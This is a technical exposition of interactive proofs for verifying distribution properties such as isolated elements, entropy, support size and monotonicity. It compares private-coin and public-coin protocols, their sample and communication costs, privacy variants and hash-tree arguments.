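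Half of the numbers sent are 3s or 7s, and the prover guesses wrong on half of those, so it gets each sample wrong with probability 1/4. It passes four samples with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 0.32, which is below the 1/3 that soundness allows. It passes 20 samples with probability of about 0.003.

If the probabilities are unequal, the prover can do slightly better by always guessing the likelier original, so that it is wrong only when the original was the less likely of the two. For each sample, this happens with probability equal to half the sum, over all consecutive pairs, of the smaller probability in the pair. Removing the less likely member of every consecutive pair leaves only isolated outcomes, so if D is ε-far from the property, this must remove at least ε of the probability. The sum is therefore at least ε, and the prover gets each sample wrong with probability at least ε/2. About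 2.2/ε samples are enough to catch it with probability 2/3, which is 22 samples for ε = 0.1.

N doesn't appear in this calculation. It affects only the length of the messages, because each number takes log₂N bits to write down. If the outcomes are strings of 100 bits, N is 2¹⁰⁰, and the verifier's 22 numbers take 2,200 bits, as does the reply.

### What the same claim costs without secret coins

A verifier working alone could look for two consecutive numbers among its samples. If D is spread over much of the domain, this takes on the order of √N draws, as in the birthday problem. With N = 2¹⁰⁰, that is about 10¹⁵ draws. Chiesa and Gur proved that no other test can improve on √N by more than a logarithmic factor.

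The proof uses a communication problem. Alice and Bob each have a string of k bits, and each sends one message to a referee, who must decide whether the strings are equal. Newman and Szegedy proved in 1996 that if Alice and Bob share no random bits, their messages must contain at least order √k bits. Given a good test for isolated outcomes, Alice and Bob first encode their strings with an error-correcting code, so that if the strings are different, the encodings differ in at least a third of their positions. They assign three consecutive outcomes to each position. A 0 in that position selects the first outcome, a 1 selects the second, and nothing selects the third.

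Alice and Bob then send the referee random draws from the outcomes they selected, and the referee mixes the draws. If the strings are equal, no two consecutive outcomes can occur in the mixture. If they differ, both the first and the second outcome can occur in a third of the positions, and the mixture is far from the property. A test that needs s samples would therefore let the referee compare the strings using order s·log N bits. Since k can be proportional to N, s must be at least of order √N/log N.

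A written proof would reduce the number of samples to order 1/ε. The prover could list all the outcomes that can occur, and the verifier could check that the list has no consecutive entries and contains all its samples. But with N = 2¹⁰⁰, the list might have 2⁹⁹ entries. If the verifier instead interacts with the prover and keeps its coin flips secret, they need to exchange only a few thousand bits.

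Trying every possible message from the prover doesn't work against the isolated-elements protocol. The list of true originals would pass whatever D is, so a verifier who tried every reply would always find one that it accepts. The protocol relies on the fact that a prover's ability to work out that reply from the shifted numbers depends on D.

### Public coins

If the verifier revealed its coins, the prover could undo every shift whether or not the claim was true. In an AM protocol, the verifier can't send disguised samples. Chiesa and Gur proved that such protocols face the same kind of limit as written proofs. If the parties exchange c bits and the verifier draws s samples, c·s must be at least of order s′, however many rounds there are.

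The proof again replaces the prover with a search. An AM verifier can draw all its samples after the conversation, so each complete conversation amounts to an ordinary test, a rule for accepting or rejecting s samples. There are at most 2^c conversations, and with order c batches of s samples, a verifier working alone can estimate how often each rule accepts. It then works backwards through the conversations, averaging over the possible random bits when the next message is the verifier's and taking the prover's best option when it is the prover's. The averaging is needed because a few unlucky choices of random bits might let a lying prover succeed every time, so finding one conversation that leads to acceptance isn't enough. The final value is close to the probability that the best possible prover would succeed, which is at least 2/3 if D has the property and at most 1/3 if D is far from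 it.

For the isolated-elements claim with N = 2¹⁰⁰, the product c·s must be roughly 10¹³ or more, ignoring constants, so at least one of c and s is over three million. With secret coins, 22 samples and 4,400 bits are enough.

This gap is surprising, because for claims about a known input, private coins are essentially no more powerful than public ones. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the verifier's samples. A prover who knows the input and sees the verifier's coins can work out every message the verifier might send, but when the claim is about a distribution, those messages can also depend on the samples, which the coins don't reveal.

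Du and colleagues also proved that the advantage disappears if the verifier's messages depend very little on any single sample. They studied protocols with one message each way that satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one sample can change the probability of any transcript. If the limit is strict enough (a privacy parameter of order 1/√s or less, with a similarly small allowance for exceptions), an equivalent public-coin protocol exists that uses about the same resources. Roughly speaking, the verifier would have sent much the same message with a different set of samples, so a prover who knows D can generate a suitable message itself. By contrast, the messages in the isolated-elements protocol consist of the verifier's own samples, lightly disguised.

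Chiesa and Gur gave a public-coin protocol for support size that comes within logarithmic factors of the limit. Suppose the domain has a million outcomes, and each outcome that can occur has probability at least one in a million. The prover claims that at most 300,000 outcomes can occur, but 600,000 can. The parties divide the domain into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 outcomes each.

1. The prover states how many outcomes can occur in each block. The verifier rejects if the total is over 300,000.
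2. The verifier picks 20 blocks at random and announces them.
3. The prover lists the outcomes that can occur in those blocks, and the lists must match the numbers it gave earlier.
4. The verifier draws its samples and rejects if one falls in a chosen block but isn't on the list.

The prover has to leave out at least 300,000 outcomes, an average of 300 per block. At least 15% of the blocks are therefore missing 150 or more, and the verifier picks at least one of these blocks with probability 96%. The missing outcomes in that block have a total probability of at least 0.00015, so 20,000 samples will include one of them with probability 95%. The prover has to list only about 6,000 outcomes instead of 300,000. With about √N blocks, the number of samples and the number of outcomes listed are both of order √N, up to logarithmic factors.

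No known written proof does as well on this problem, though none has been ruled out. Du and colleagues report that there is no known case in which public-coin conversation is more powerful than a written proof. *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (Herman, 2024) gives a public-coin protocol for label-invariant properties in general. The number of samples and the amount of communication are each about N^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million outcomes. Their product is about N^(4/3), while the lower bound for entropy is about N. Whether a more efficient public-coin protocol exists is an open question.

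### Why verifying uniformity takes √N samples

Even with secret coins, a verifier checking the claim that D is uniform needs order √N/ε² samples, as it would without a prover. This is because only one distribution is uniform, so the simulation argument of Chiesa and Gur turns any protocol into a test without a prover.

The argument also applies to many other claims, as long as some distribution that satisfies the claim is hard to distinguish from those that are far from satisfying it. Consider the claim that a distribution over 2²⁰ outcomes has at least 19.5 bits of entropy. The uniform distribution satisfies it, with 20 bits. A distribution that is uniform over an unknown half of the outcomes has 19 bits, and reaching 19.5 would require moving about 0.11 of its probability to the other half, so it is about 0.11-far from the property. A verifier could take any protocol for this claim, simulate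 the prover for the uniform distribution, and use the protocol to tell these two distributions apart. That takes order √N samples, so the protocol must use at least as many. A prover can therefore reduce the number of samples needed to verify high entropy from order N/log N to about √N, but no further.

Canonne and colleagues note that the same bound holds for the claim that two unknown distributions are identical, since one of them might be uniform. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) applies the idea to protocols that verify how well a predictor performs on unknown data. A tester learns whether the real data resemble a reference distribution by running such a protocol with a simulated prover that has seen only the reference.

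The bound doesn't cover the isolated-elements claim. For any distribution that satisfies the claim, a verifier who knows its possible outcomes can distinguish it from a distribution D that is ε-far from the property. Each draw from D falls outside those outcomes with probability at least ε, so order 1/ε draws are enough. The same reasoning applies to the claim that at most half of the outcomes can occur.

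Canonne and colleagues question how much the √N bound matters in practice. They imagine a customer deciding whether to buy a dataset. The customer is unlikely to have √N samples from it already, but also has little reason to pay for uniform data, which anyone can generate. A seller is more likely to claim that the data are far from uniform, and a verifier can check that claim with a constant number of samples.

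## Verifying entropy, support size and distance from uniform

If the prover sends the probability of each of the N outcomes, the verifier can check any property with about √N samples, but it must read N numbers. Most of that list is unnecessary for label-invariant properties such as entropy, support size and distance from the uniform distribution. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) gives a protocol for all such properties in which the number of samples, the verifier's running time and the length of the messages are each about √N, apart from factors that depend on log N and on the accuracy. However, the honest prover in that protocol would take far too long to run. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) gives a simpler protocol that needs similar numbers of samples, verifier time and communication, and its honest prover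 runs in time only slightly more than proportional to N.

### Why a histogram is enough

Renaming the outcomes doesn't change a label-invariant property, so whether D has the property depends only on how many outcomes have each probability. Suppose that 16 outcomes have these probabilities:

| Probability of each outcome | Number of outcomes | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 0.25 |
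| 1/32 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

The support size is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. The entropy is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.25 bits, since log₂(1/p) is 2, 4 and 5 for the three kinds of outcome that can occur. The distance from uniform is 0.375, because the probabilities of two outcomes each exceed 1/16 by 3/16. The middle column isn't necessary, since dividing the total probability of each kind by the probability of a single outcome gives the number of outcomes.

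A distribution over a million outcomes may have a million different probabilities, so the bucket histogram groups outcomes with similar probabilities and records the total probability of each group. Herman and Rothblum choose a small number τ and put an outcome in bucket j if its probability is between e^(jτ)/N and e^((j+1)τ)/N, where N is the number of outcomes. With τ = 0.01, probabilities in the same bucket differ by at most about 1%. One extra bucket holds every outcome with probability at most τ²/N, and their total probability is at most τ². For a million outcomes and τ = 0.01, there are about 2,300 buckets.

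If two distributions have the same histogram, renaming the outcomes of one can bring it within a distance of about τ of the other. The histogram therefore determines D's distance from any label-invariant property to within about τ. To be fast, the verifier also needs a fast way to calculate this distance from the histogram, and one exists for all three quantities in the example.

Verifying entropy requires a more accurate histogram than verifying support size or distance from uniform. Moving a small share of the probability can change the entropy by about log₂N times that share, so to verify the entropy of a distribution over 2²⁰ outcomes to within 0.1 bits, the verifier needs a histogram accurate to about 0.005. Verifying support size requires the usual assumption that every outcome that can occur has probability at least 1/N.

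If every sample came with its bucket number, the verifier could estimate the histogram by counting, and the number of samples needed would depend on the number of buckets, which grows only with log N. But the verifier can't tell from a single draw from D how likely that outcome was. So the prover supplies the bucket numbers, and the verifier has to check them.

### Mixing samples with uniform draws

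The protocol has two messages:

1. The verifier makes a list of outcomes, flipping a fair coin for each entry. On heads it draws the entry from D, and on tails it picks one of the N outcomes uniformly. It sends the list to the prover and keeps the coin flips secret.
2. The prover labels each entry with its bucket, or with "can't occur".

The verifier rejects immediately if the same outcome has two different labels, or if any entry it drew from D has the label "can't occur". It then compares the number of draws from D with the number of uniform draws under each label. Suppose N is a million and D has half its probability on 125,000 outcomes of probability 4/N and the other half on 500,000 outcomes of probability 1/N. The other 375,000 outcomes can't occur. If the list contains 10,000 entries of each kind and the labels are honest, the expected counts are:

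| Label | Draws from D | Uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
| 4/N | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 1/N | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Can't occur | 0 | 3,750 |

The outcomes labeled 4/N have half the probability, so there must be 0.5/(4/N) = N/8 of them, and a uniform draw lands on one with probability 1/8. They therefore appear four times as often in draws from D as in uniform draws. In general, outcomes of probability c/N appear c times as often in draws from D as in uniform draws. The size check compares these frequencies, which amounts to estimating the number of outcomes in each bucket in two ways.

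Suppose the prover wants to understate the support size and labels all the 1/N outcomes as 2/N. This label should have twice as many draws from D as uniform draws, but it has 5,000 of each. To pass the size check, the prover would have to relabel half of the uniform draws and none of the draws from D. The prover can't do this, because an entry with true probability 1/N is equally likely to be either kind. If the prover labels some of these entries "can't occur", about half of them will be draws from D, and the verifier rejects if there is even one.

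The secret coins don't prevent the opposite lie. A prover who knows D can recognize the uniform draws that landed on impossible outcomes and label them as it likes. Suppose it labels all the 4/N outcomes as 2/N, so that this label covers 5,000 draws from D and 1,250 uniform draws. If it also gives the label to 1,250 of the uniform draws on impossible outcomes, the ratio becomes two to one and the size check passes, although the labels imply a support of 750,000 outcomes instead of 625,000.

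### The collision test

To catch this lie, the verifier draws 10,000 fresh samples from D and counts, for each label, how often they match the earlier draws from D with that label. There are 5,000 earlier draws with the label 2/N. If that label were correct, each fresh sample would match each of them with probability 2/N, giving about 100 matches in all. Their true probability is 4/N, so the verifier sees about 200 and rejects. This test needs no more messages, and the prover has already committed to its labels.

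Counting matches checks only the average probability of the outcomes under a label, so a prover could mix outcomes to get the right average. For example, it could give the label 2/N to all of the 1/N outcomes and half of the 4/N outcomes. Of the 7,500 draws from D with this label, 5,000 would have probability 1/N and 2,500 would have probability 4/N. The average is 2/N, so the collision test passes. But 5,000 + 625 = 5,625 uniform draws would also have this label, and the size check allows only 3,750. The prover can add uniform draws to a label but can't remove them, so the verifier rejects.

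Herman and Rothblum prove that no other mixture works either. Suppose the draws from D with the label c/N have true probabilities cᵢ/N. The collision test requires the average of cᵢ to be c, and the size check requires the average of 1/cᵢ to be at most 1/c. But if the average of cᵢ is c, then by Jensen's inequality the average of 1/cᵢ is at least 1/c, with equality only if all the cᵢ are the same. So both checks can pass only if every label is correct. In the mixture above, the average of cᵢ is 2, as required, but the average of 1/cᵢ is 0.75, which is above the limit of 0.5.

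The counts vary randomly, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. The tolerance must be small because modest errors in the labels have little effect on these averages. If half of the probabilities under a label are 10% too high and half are 10% too low, the average of cᵢ is exactly right and the average of 1/cᵢ is only 1% too high. To notice errors of 10%, the verifier has to measure the averages to better than 1%, which steeply increases the number of samples it needs.

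The protocol needs more than √N samples of each kind because the collision test needs enough matches between them. If D's outcomes each have probability about 1/N, two samples of size s have about s²/N matches. With a million outcomes, s = 1,000 gives about one match, from which the verifier can learn almost nothing, while s = 10,000 gives about 100. Any protocol that uses only plain samples needs at least order √N of them to verify these three quantities.

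### Very common and very rare outcomes

The secret coins do little to hide the source of a draw when its outcome is very common under D. Suppose that half of D's probability is on 50 outcomes of probability 0.01 each. Among 10,000 uniform draws, the expected number that land on these 50 outcomes is 0.5, compared with 5,000 among 10,000 draws from D. The prover can be almost certain that a draw with one of these outcomes came from D, and the verifier has too few uniform draws with these outcomes to make a comparison.

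The verifier doesn't need help with these outcomes. Each appears about 100 times in 10,000 draws from D, so the verifier can estimate its probability directly. Herman and Rothblum do this for outcomes with probability above roughly 1/√N. There can be at most √N of them, and a sample somewhat larger than √N contains each many times. The verifier then uses the prover only for the rest of the distribution.

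Very rare outcomes allow a different kind of lie. If an outcome has probability 0.001/N, an entry on the list with this outcome is 1,000 times as likely to be a uniform draw as a draw from D, so the prover can label it "can't occur" with little risk. Mislabeling these outcomes barely affects the distance from uniform, because together they have at most 0.001 of the probability. But it could seriously distort the support size, since there might be hundreds of thousands of them. The assumption that every possible outcome has probability at least 1/N rules out such rare outcomes.

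### How much work the honest prover has to do

The honest prover in the 2023 protocol only looks up the probability of each entry on the list, and it doesn't need to know D exactly. Herman and Rothblum show that it can estimate all the probabilities accurately enough from about N samples, ignoring factors of log N and the accuracy. The prover may assign an outcome near the edge of a bucket to the next bucket, but the verifier's tolerance allows for this. Estimating entropy or support size without proving anything already takes order N/log N samples, so proving the answer increases the number of samples by only logarithmic factors.

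The 2022 protocol also uses a collision test, but follows it with a much more demanding step. For example, the claim might be that D is uniform over some set of S outcomes. If D passes the collision test but is at distance σ from every such distribution, its entropy must exceed log₂S by an amount of order σ². The verifier therefore asks the prover to show that the entropy is at most log₂S, using a method from statistical zero knowledge.

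This method first magnifies the small difference in entropy. The verifier combines about log N/σ² samples into one long string and applies an extractor, a function that turns an unpredictable string into a shorter, nearly uniform one. If the entropy is as low as claimed, the extractor can produce only a small fraction of the possible outputs, but if the entropy is higher, the output is almost uniform. The verifier secretly chooses to send either the extractor's output or a uniformly random string, and the prover must say which it received. An honest prover can tell by checking whether any combination of samples could have produced the string, but there are about N^(log N/σ²) combinations. With a million outcomes and σ = 0.1, that number has roughly 12,000 digits, ignoring constants.

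### Using public coins

Both of these protocols depend on secret coins and require the verifier to send its own samples to the prover. In Herman's public-coin protocol, the verifier sends only a list of uniformly chosen outcomes, and the prover replies with the probability of each one. The verifier sorts the outcomes into buckets and then draws two fresh samples from D. The prover has already replied, so its answers can't depend on these samples.

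For each bucket, the verifier counts matches between the listed outcomes and its first sample to check the average probability. It also counts three-way matches, in which a listed outcome appears in both samples. An outcome of probability p appears at a given position in both samples with probability p², so the verifier can use the three-way count to check the average of p². If the average of p² equals the square of the average of p, the variance of p is zero and all the probabilities in the bucket are the same.

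For example, suppose half of the outcomes labeled 2/N have probability 1/N and the other half have 3/N. Their average probability is still 2/N, so the number of ordinary matches is as expected. But the average of the squared probabilities is (1/N² + 9/N²)/2 = 5/N², when it should be 4/N². The verifier therefore sees 25% too many three-way matches and rejects if its samples are large enough.

Three-way matches are much rarer than two-way matches, so the protocol needs more samples. With s listed outcomes and two samples of size s, there are about s³/N² three-way matches when the probabilities are near 1/N, which is only about one match when s = N^(2/3). The 2023 protocol uses secret coins, which let the verifier do its second check by comparing counts, so two-way matches are enough. The table lists the resources all three protocols need, omitting factors that depend on log N and the accuracy.

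| Protocol | Verifier's samples | Communication | Honest prover's time | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman and Rothblum, 2022 | √N | √N | More than any power of N | Private |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2023 | √N | √N | N | Private |
| Herman, 2024 | N^(2/3) | N^(2/3) | N | Public |

Herman points out that public coins are also important for making a protocol non-interactive through the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the prover computes the verifier's random messages with a hash function. The prover could then publish one document for many verifiers to check, though the guarantee would depend on a cryptographic assumption.

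### Comparing outcomes two at a time

Even √N samples are too many when the domain is very large, so Biswas and colleagues gave the verifier pairwise conditional sampling, which lets it name two outcomes and receive a sample restricted to them. The verifier can then check any label-invariant property with a prover's help, using a number of samples and queries that grows only as a power of log N. Some of these properties take at least order N^(1/3) queries without a prover.

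The messages are still about √N long, and the number of rounds grows as a power of log N. For a domain of 10¹² outcomes, the two parties would exchange roughly a million outcomes, which is practical. For a domain of 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes, the communication would be impractical, however few queries the verifier makes.

Pairwise queries give the verifier an obvious way to check the prover's labels. The verifier draws samples, asks the prover for the bucket of each, and queries the samples in pairs. If the labels imply that x has probability 4/N and y has probability 1/N, a query on the pair should return x 80% of the time. If the true probabilities were 2/N and 1/N, it would return x only 67% of the time, and a few hundred queries would show the difference.

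But this check has a weakness, because the queries reveal only ratios of probabilities. Biswas and colleagues describe a prover who multiplies every label by the same factor. Suppose the domain has 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes and D is uniform over 2²⁵ of them, so its entropy is 25 bits. The prover labels every sample with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ instead of 2⁻²⁵ and claims 50 bits of entropy. The samples are all equally likely, so every pairwise query returns each of its two outcomes half the time, as the labels predict. The verifier might eventually notice repeated samples, but it would need thousands of draws here, and the number grows as a power of N.

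A single verified probability stops this attack. If the verifier knows that some outcome y has probability 2⁻²⁵, it can compare each sample with y and find that all of them have about the same probability, so the offset must be zero. In general, one such outcome isn't enough, because comparing two outcomes takes very many queries when one is a million times as likely as the other. The verifier therefore obtains a verified probability for an outcome in each bucket that holds a significant share of D, and compares each sample with one of similar probability.

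To verify the probability of y, the verifier converts the claim into one about the number of outcomes that are about as likely as y. It draws samples, compares them with y, and estimates the total probability of these outcomes. Suppose this total is 0.4 and the prover claims that y has probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. There should then be about 0.4/(4 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 10⁹ such outcomes. There must be fewer if y is more likely than claimed, and more if it is less likely.

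If the claimed set is small, the prover can simply list it. The verifier checks that its own samples from the set are on the list, and uses pairwise queries to check that randomly chosen entries belong there. For a set of 10⁹ outcomes in a domain of 10¹², a list would be too long, so the verifier uses two other tests:

- To catch a prover who exaggerates the size, the verifier sends 3,000 uniformly chosen outcomes and asks for one that is in the set. If the claim is true, the list contains at least one with probability 95%. If the set has only 10⁷ members, this probability is 3%. The verifier can check any answer with pairwise queries.
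- To catch a prover who understates the size, the verifier hides one real sample from the set among 100 uniformly chosen outcomes and asks the prover to find it. If the claim is true, the others probably contain no members of the set, and an honest prover succeeds about 95% of the time. If the set really has 10¹¹ members, about ten of the others belong to it as well, and the prover can only guess, succeeding about 10% of the time.

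These examples use sets that are 100 times too small or too large. The full protocol repeats and refines the tests to verify a probability to within a factor close to 1. Listing the set takes little communication when the set is small, and the tests with uniform outcomes take little when it is large. Sets of about √N outcomes require the most, so the protocol's communication is about √N.

### Keeping the verifier's samples private

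In the protocols with secret coins, the verifier sends its samples to a party it doesn't trust, which could be unacceptable if the samples are medical records, for example. Du and colleagues use differential privacy to limit what the messages and the final decision reveal. With privacy parameter η, adding or removing one sample can change the probability of any transcript by at most a factor of e^η, though some versions allow small exceptions. A smaller η gives more privacy.

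In a public-coin protocol, only the verifier's decision to accept or reject can reveal anything about its samples. Du and colleagues show that a simple change makes any such protocol private. If the original uses s samples, the verifier draws 6s/η, uses a random s of them, and then reverses its decision with probability 1/6. Each sample has an η/6 chance of being used, so changing it alters the probability of acceptance by at most η/6. The random reversals give both decisions a probability of at least 1/6, so changing one sample increases the probability of either decision by at most a factor of 1 + η. If the original protocol is right with probability 5/6, the private one is right with probability at least 25/36, or about 69%.

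This method multiplies the number of samples by 6/η, which is 60 when η = 0.1. For label-invariant properties, Du and colleagues reduced this factor by adapting Herman's protocol. The verifier adds random noise to its counts of matches before checking them. The protocol must already tolerate variation in these counts from one sample to another, so moderate noise does little harm. The number of samples rises from about N^(2/3) to about (N/η)^(2/3), which is a factor of about 4.6 when η = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

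If one outcome appears many times in one of the verifier's samples, a single record in the other sample can greatly change the number of three-way matches, and hiding that change would take a lot of noise. So the verifier first runs a check, also noisy, that no listed outcome appears too often in either sample, and rejects if one does. This protocol needs the allowance for exceptions because the noise in this check has a small probability of hiding an outcome that appears too often.

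The 2023 protocol already provides some privacy, though very little, because the prover can't be sure which entries are real samples. The entry corresponding to the verifier's sample is a particular record with probability just over 1/2 if the verifier holds that record, and 1/(2N) if it holds a different one. These probabilities differ by a factor of about N, so η is about 14 for a million outcomes. Du and colleagues proved that if the verifier randomizes each sample separately in this way, but with η below order 1/√(log s), a public-coin protocol can do just as well. A two-message protocol therefore can't combine strong privacy of this kind with the advantage of secret coins.

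A leak in a protocol like this is easy to overlook. In an earlier version of their paper, Du and colleagues also claimed to have private arguments, in which the prover commits to a full description of D and the verifier asks for parts of it. They withdrew this claim because the verifier based some of its questions on its own samples, which revealed those samples to the prover.

For some claims, privacy requires almost no extra samples. Suppose a prover claims that 20 yes-or-no attributes in a population are independent of one another. There are 2²⁰ possible combinations, but the prover only has to send the 20 attribute frequencies. These determine what D must be if the claim is true, and the verifier tests its samples against that distribution. If D is ε-far from every distribution with independent attributes, it is ε-far from this one, whatever numbers the prover sends. Du and colleagues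 give a private version that uses order √N/ε² + √N/(ε√η) samples when this is less than N. The second term comes from the privacy requirement, and it is smaller than the first when η is above ε². At distance 0.1, the verifier can set η as low as about 0.01 without much increase in the number of samples.

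## Verifying any decidable property, and verifying learned predictors

A bucket histogram isn't enough to check a claim about which outcomes are likely. Suppose there are N = 1,000,000 possible customer records, half for adults and half for children, and a company claims that most of the probability in its data is on the adult records. A uniform distribution over the adult records satisfies the claim, while a uniform distribution over the children's records gives adults no probability at all. Yet both have the same histogram, with 500,000 outcomes of probability 2/N and 500,000 of probability zero.

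A verifier could check this claim without a prover by counting adults in a few hundred samples, but other claims that depend on labels are much harder. Suppose each outcome is a patient's profile of 20 yes-or-no risk factors, so N is 2²⁰. The claim is that the distribution is monotone, meaning adding a risk factor never makes a profile less common among a hospital's patients. With only two factors, the distribution might give probability 0.1 to patients with neither, 0.2 and 0.3 to those with one, and 0.4 to those with both. Swapping the 0.1 and the 0.4 makes the claim false without changing the histogram. According to Herman and Rothblum, the best known test for monotonicity without a prover uses order N/(ε² log N) samples. For 20 factors and ε = 0.1, that is about 7.6 million, ignoring constants.

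Chiesa and Gur's written proof works for every property and uses about √N samples, but the verifier has to read a list of N probabilities. Later protocols avoid sending that list.

### A proof for properties that shallow circuits decide

*Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) gives a protocol for any property that a shallow circuit can decide from the full list of probabilities. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between an input and the output. Adding the probabilities of all the adult records takes hundreds of thousands of additions, but a circuit can do many of them in parallel, so the chain is short.

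The protocol represents D as a long string of bits. In the simplest case, both parties know that D is uniform over 500,000 of a million outcomes, but the verifier doesn't know which ones. The string has one bit for each outcome, which is 1 if the outcome can occur. The verifier shuffles the positions so that the 1s are spread evenly, and the protocol continues as follows:

1. The parties use an existing interactive proof to discuss whether the string satisfies the circuit. The verifier doesn't need to see the string during this conversation. At the end, they have divided the string into blocks, and the prover has committed itself to a claim about each block. If D has the property, all these claims are true. If D is far from the property, a constant fraction of them are false.
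2. The verifier selects some blocks. It picks about half of them at random. For each of the others, it draws a sample from D and picks the block that contains the sampled outcome. It doesn't tell the prover which blocks are which.
3. The prover sends the contents of the selected blocks, and the verifier checks them against the claims.
4. The verifier also checks that every outcome it sampled has a 1, and that the randomly chosen blocks don't contain too many 1s.

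To pass step 3, a lying prover must change at least one bit in every selected block with a false claim. If it only changes 0s to 1s, the verifier will see too many 1s, so it must also change some 1s to 0s. Suppose each block has 100 positions, about 50 of which hold a 1. There is an even chance that the verifier picked a given block because of a sample, so each 1 in the block has about a 1 in 100 chance of being that sample. A prover that erases a 1 in each of 300 blocks has only about a 5% chance of escaping detection. With the best block size, this simple case takes about N^(1/3) samples and N^(2/3) bits of communication.

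For other distributions, the number of 1s for each outcome is proportional to its probability. The verifier chooses a hash function that gives each outcome a sequence of positions in a table. If the unit of probability is 0.1/N, an outcome with probability 0.3/N has 1s in its first three positions. Outcomes sometimes share a position, but this causes little error if the table is large enough.

The verifier now doesn't know how likely its samples are, so it doesn't know which positions should hold a 1. For example, an outcome's fifth position should hold a 1 only if the outcome's probability is at least five units. So the verifier guesses the size of each probability, choosing at random among powers of two, and about one guess in log N is good. After the prover has sent the blocks, the verifier reveals its samples, asks for their probabilities, and checks the answers with the 2023 protocol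 for label-invariant properties. The answers show which guesses were good, and the prover must have reported a 1 at the position for each good guess. A prover that erased one of these 1s would have to understate a probability to avoid being caught.

Even a slight understatement can hide many erased bits, so the verifier has to check the probabilities very precisely. The protocol therefore takes about N^(18/19) samples and N^(37/38) bits of communication, ignoring the dependence on accuracy and factors of log N. The communication and the verifier's running time also include a term proportional to the circuit's depth. The number of rounds is on the order of the depth times the logarithm of the number of gates, so a circuit of depth 100 with a billion gates takes about 3,000 rounds, ignoring constants. A later abstract of *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* gives a weaker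 bound of about N^0.99 for samples, communication and running time.

For a million outcomes, N^(18/19) is 483,000. By the same rough accounting, testing entropy without a prover takes about N/log N samples, or 72,000. The protocol needs fewer samples than that only when N exceeds about 4 × 10³⁶, so its importance is theoretical. It shows that a proof for such a wide range of properties doesn't need messages of length N. Herman and Rothblum calculate that if a 2023 protocol had the best conceivable dependence on accuracy, the number of samples would fall to about N^(5/6). The protocol would then need fewer samples than testing without a prover from around 24 million outcomes.

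### Committing to a distribution with a hash tree

Verification takes far fewer samples and much less communication if the guarantee only has to hold against provers with limited computing power. Herman and Rothblum's argument system has four messages and uses about √N/ε² samples and about as many bits of communication, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the level of cryptographic security. It works for any property for which a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a distribution's distance from the property, given the distribution's full list of probabilities.

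The verifier can draw samples, ask the prover for their probabilities, and test whether the samples fit the answers. The prover has to commit to a complete distribution Q before it sees any questions. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could choose each answer after seeing all the questions, and the answers might not belong to any distribution. For example, it could give 200 different outcomes a probability of 0.01 each, which already add up to 2.

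It does this with a hash tree. Take four outcomes a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

1. The verifier picks a hash function and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover puts the four probabilities at the bottom of the tree.
3. Above a and b it puts a node with their total probability, 0.70, and a hash of their two labels. Above c and d it puts a similar node with probability 0.30.
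4. At the top it puts the total, 1.00, and a hash of the two labels below. It sends only this top label, called the digest.

If the verifier later asks for the probability of c, the prover sends the labels of c and d and of the two nodes above them. The verifier checks that 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00, and that the hashes match up to the digest. With a million outcomes, the tree has 20 levels and the prover sends about 40 labels, which is less than two kilobytes with 32-byte hashes.

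The same labels show that the outcomes up to and including c have total probability 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90. The verifier can use these running totals to draw its own samples from Q. It picks a random number between 0 and 1 and asks for the first outcome at which the running total reaches that number. If the number is 0.8, the answer is c, because the total rises from 0.70 to 0.90 at c.

All of this depends on the prover being unable to find collisions, which are different inputs with the same hash. Suppose it found a collision at the top of the tree, between the labels for D and the labels for another distribution that has the claimed property. Both distributions would then have the same digest. The prover could reveal D's true probabilities when the verifier compares Q with its samples, and switch to the other distribution when the verifier checks the property. Every check would pass even though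 the claim was false. The verifier picks the hash function at the start so that the prover can't use a collision it found in advance.

Unless the prover finds a collision, the digest commits it to at most one probability for each outcome. The verifier draws on the order of √N/ε² samples from D and asks the prover to reveal their probabilities under Q. It combines these with samples from Q to test whether Q is close to D. If the test passes, the verifier can check the property on Q and needs no more samples from D.

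To check the property, the parties treat Q as a sorted string in which each outcome appears in proportion to its probability, which is "aaaabbbccd" in the example. The verifier can read any position by asking where the running total of the probabilities reaches the corresponding value. The eighth letter is c, for instance, because the total reaches 0.8 at c. The parties then use an existing type of argument about long strings, in which the verifier reads only order 1/ε positions. In the 2024 proof, the verifier could confirm only some of the 1s in its string, but here it can read any position.

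For the monotonicity claim with 20 risk factors and ε = 0.1, √N/ε² is about 102,000, compared with 7.6 million for the best known test. The protocol also works for properties in NP if the honest prover has the necessary certificate. For example, a prover who holds the decryption keys could prove a claim about encrypted records.

The verifier has to send its samples to the prover, and it is not known whether a public-coin version exists. The table compares the three general methods, ignoring factors that depend on log N, the accuracy and the security level.

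| Method | Properties | Verifier's samples | Communication | Interaction | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written list of probabilities | All | √N | N | One message | Any prover |
| Proof of 2024 | Those that shallow circuits decide | N^(18/19) | N^(37/38), plus the depth | Depth × log of circuit size | Any prover |
| Argument with a hash tree | Those that a polynomial-time algorithm decides | √N | √N | Four messages | Provers that can't find collisions |

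### How many samples the honest prover needs

In both of the interactive protocols in the table, the honest prover draws about N samples to learn the whole distribution. Testing whether D is uniform over some unknown subset of the domain takes only order N^(2/3) samples without a prover. Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them*, proved that in any protocol for this property, either the honest prover needs order N samples or the verifier needs as many as it would without a prover.

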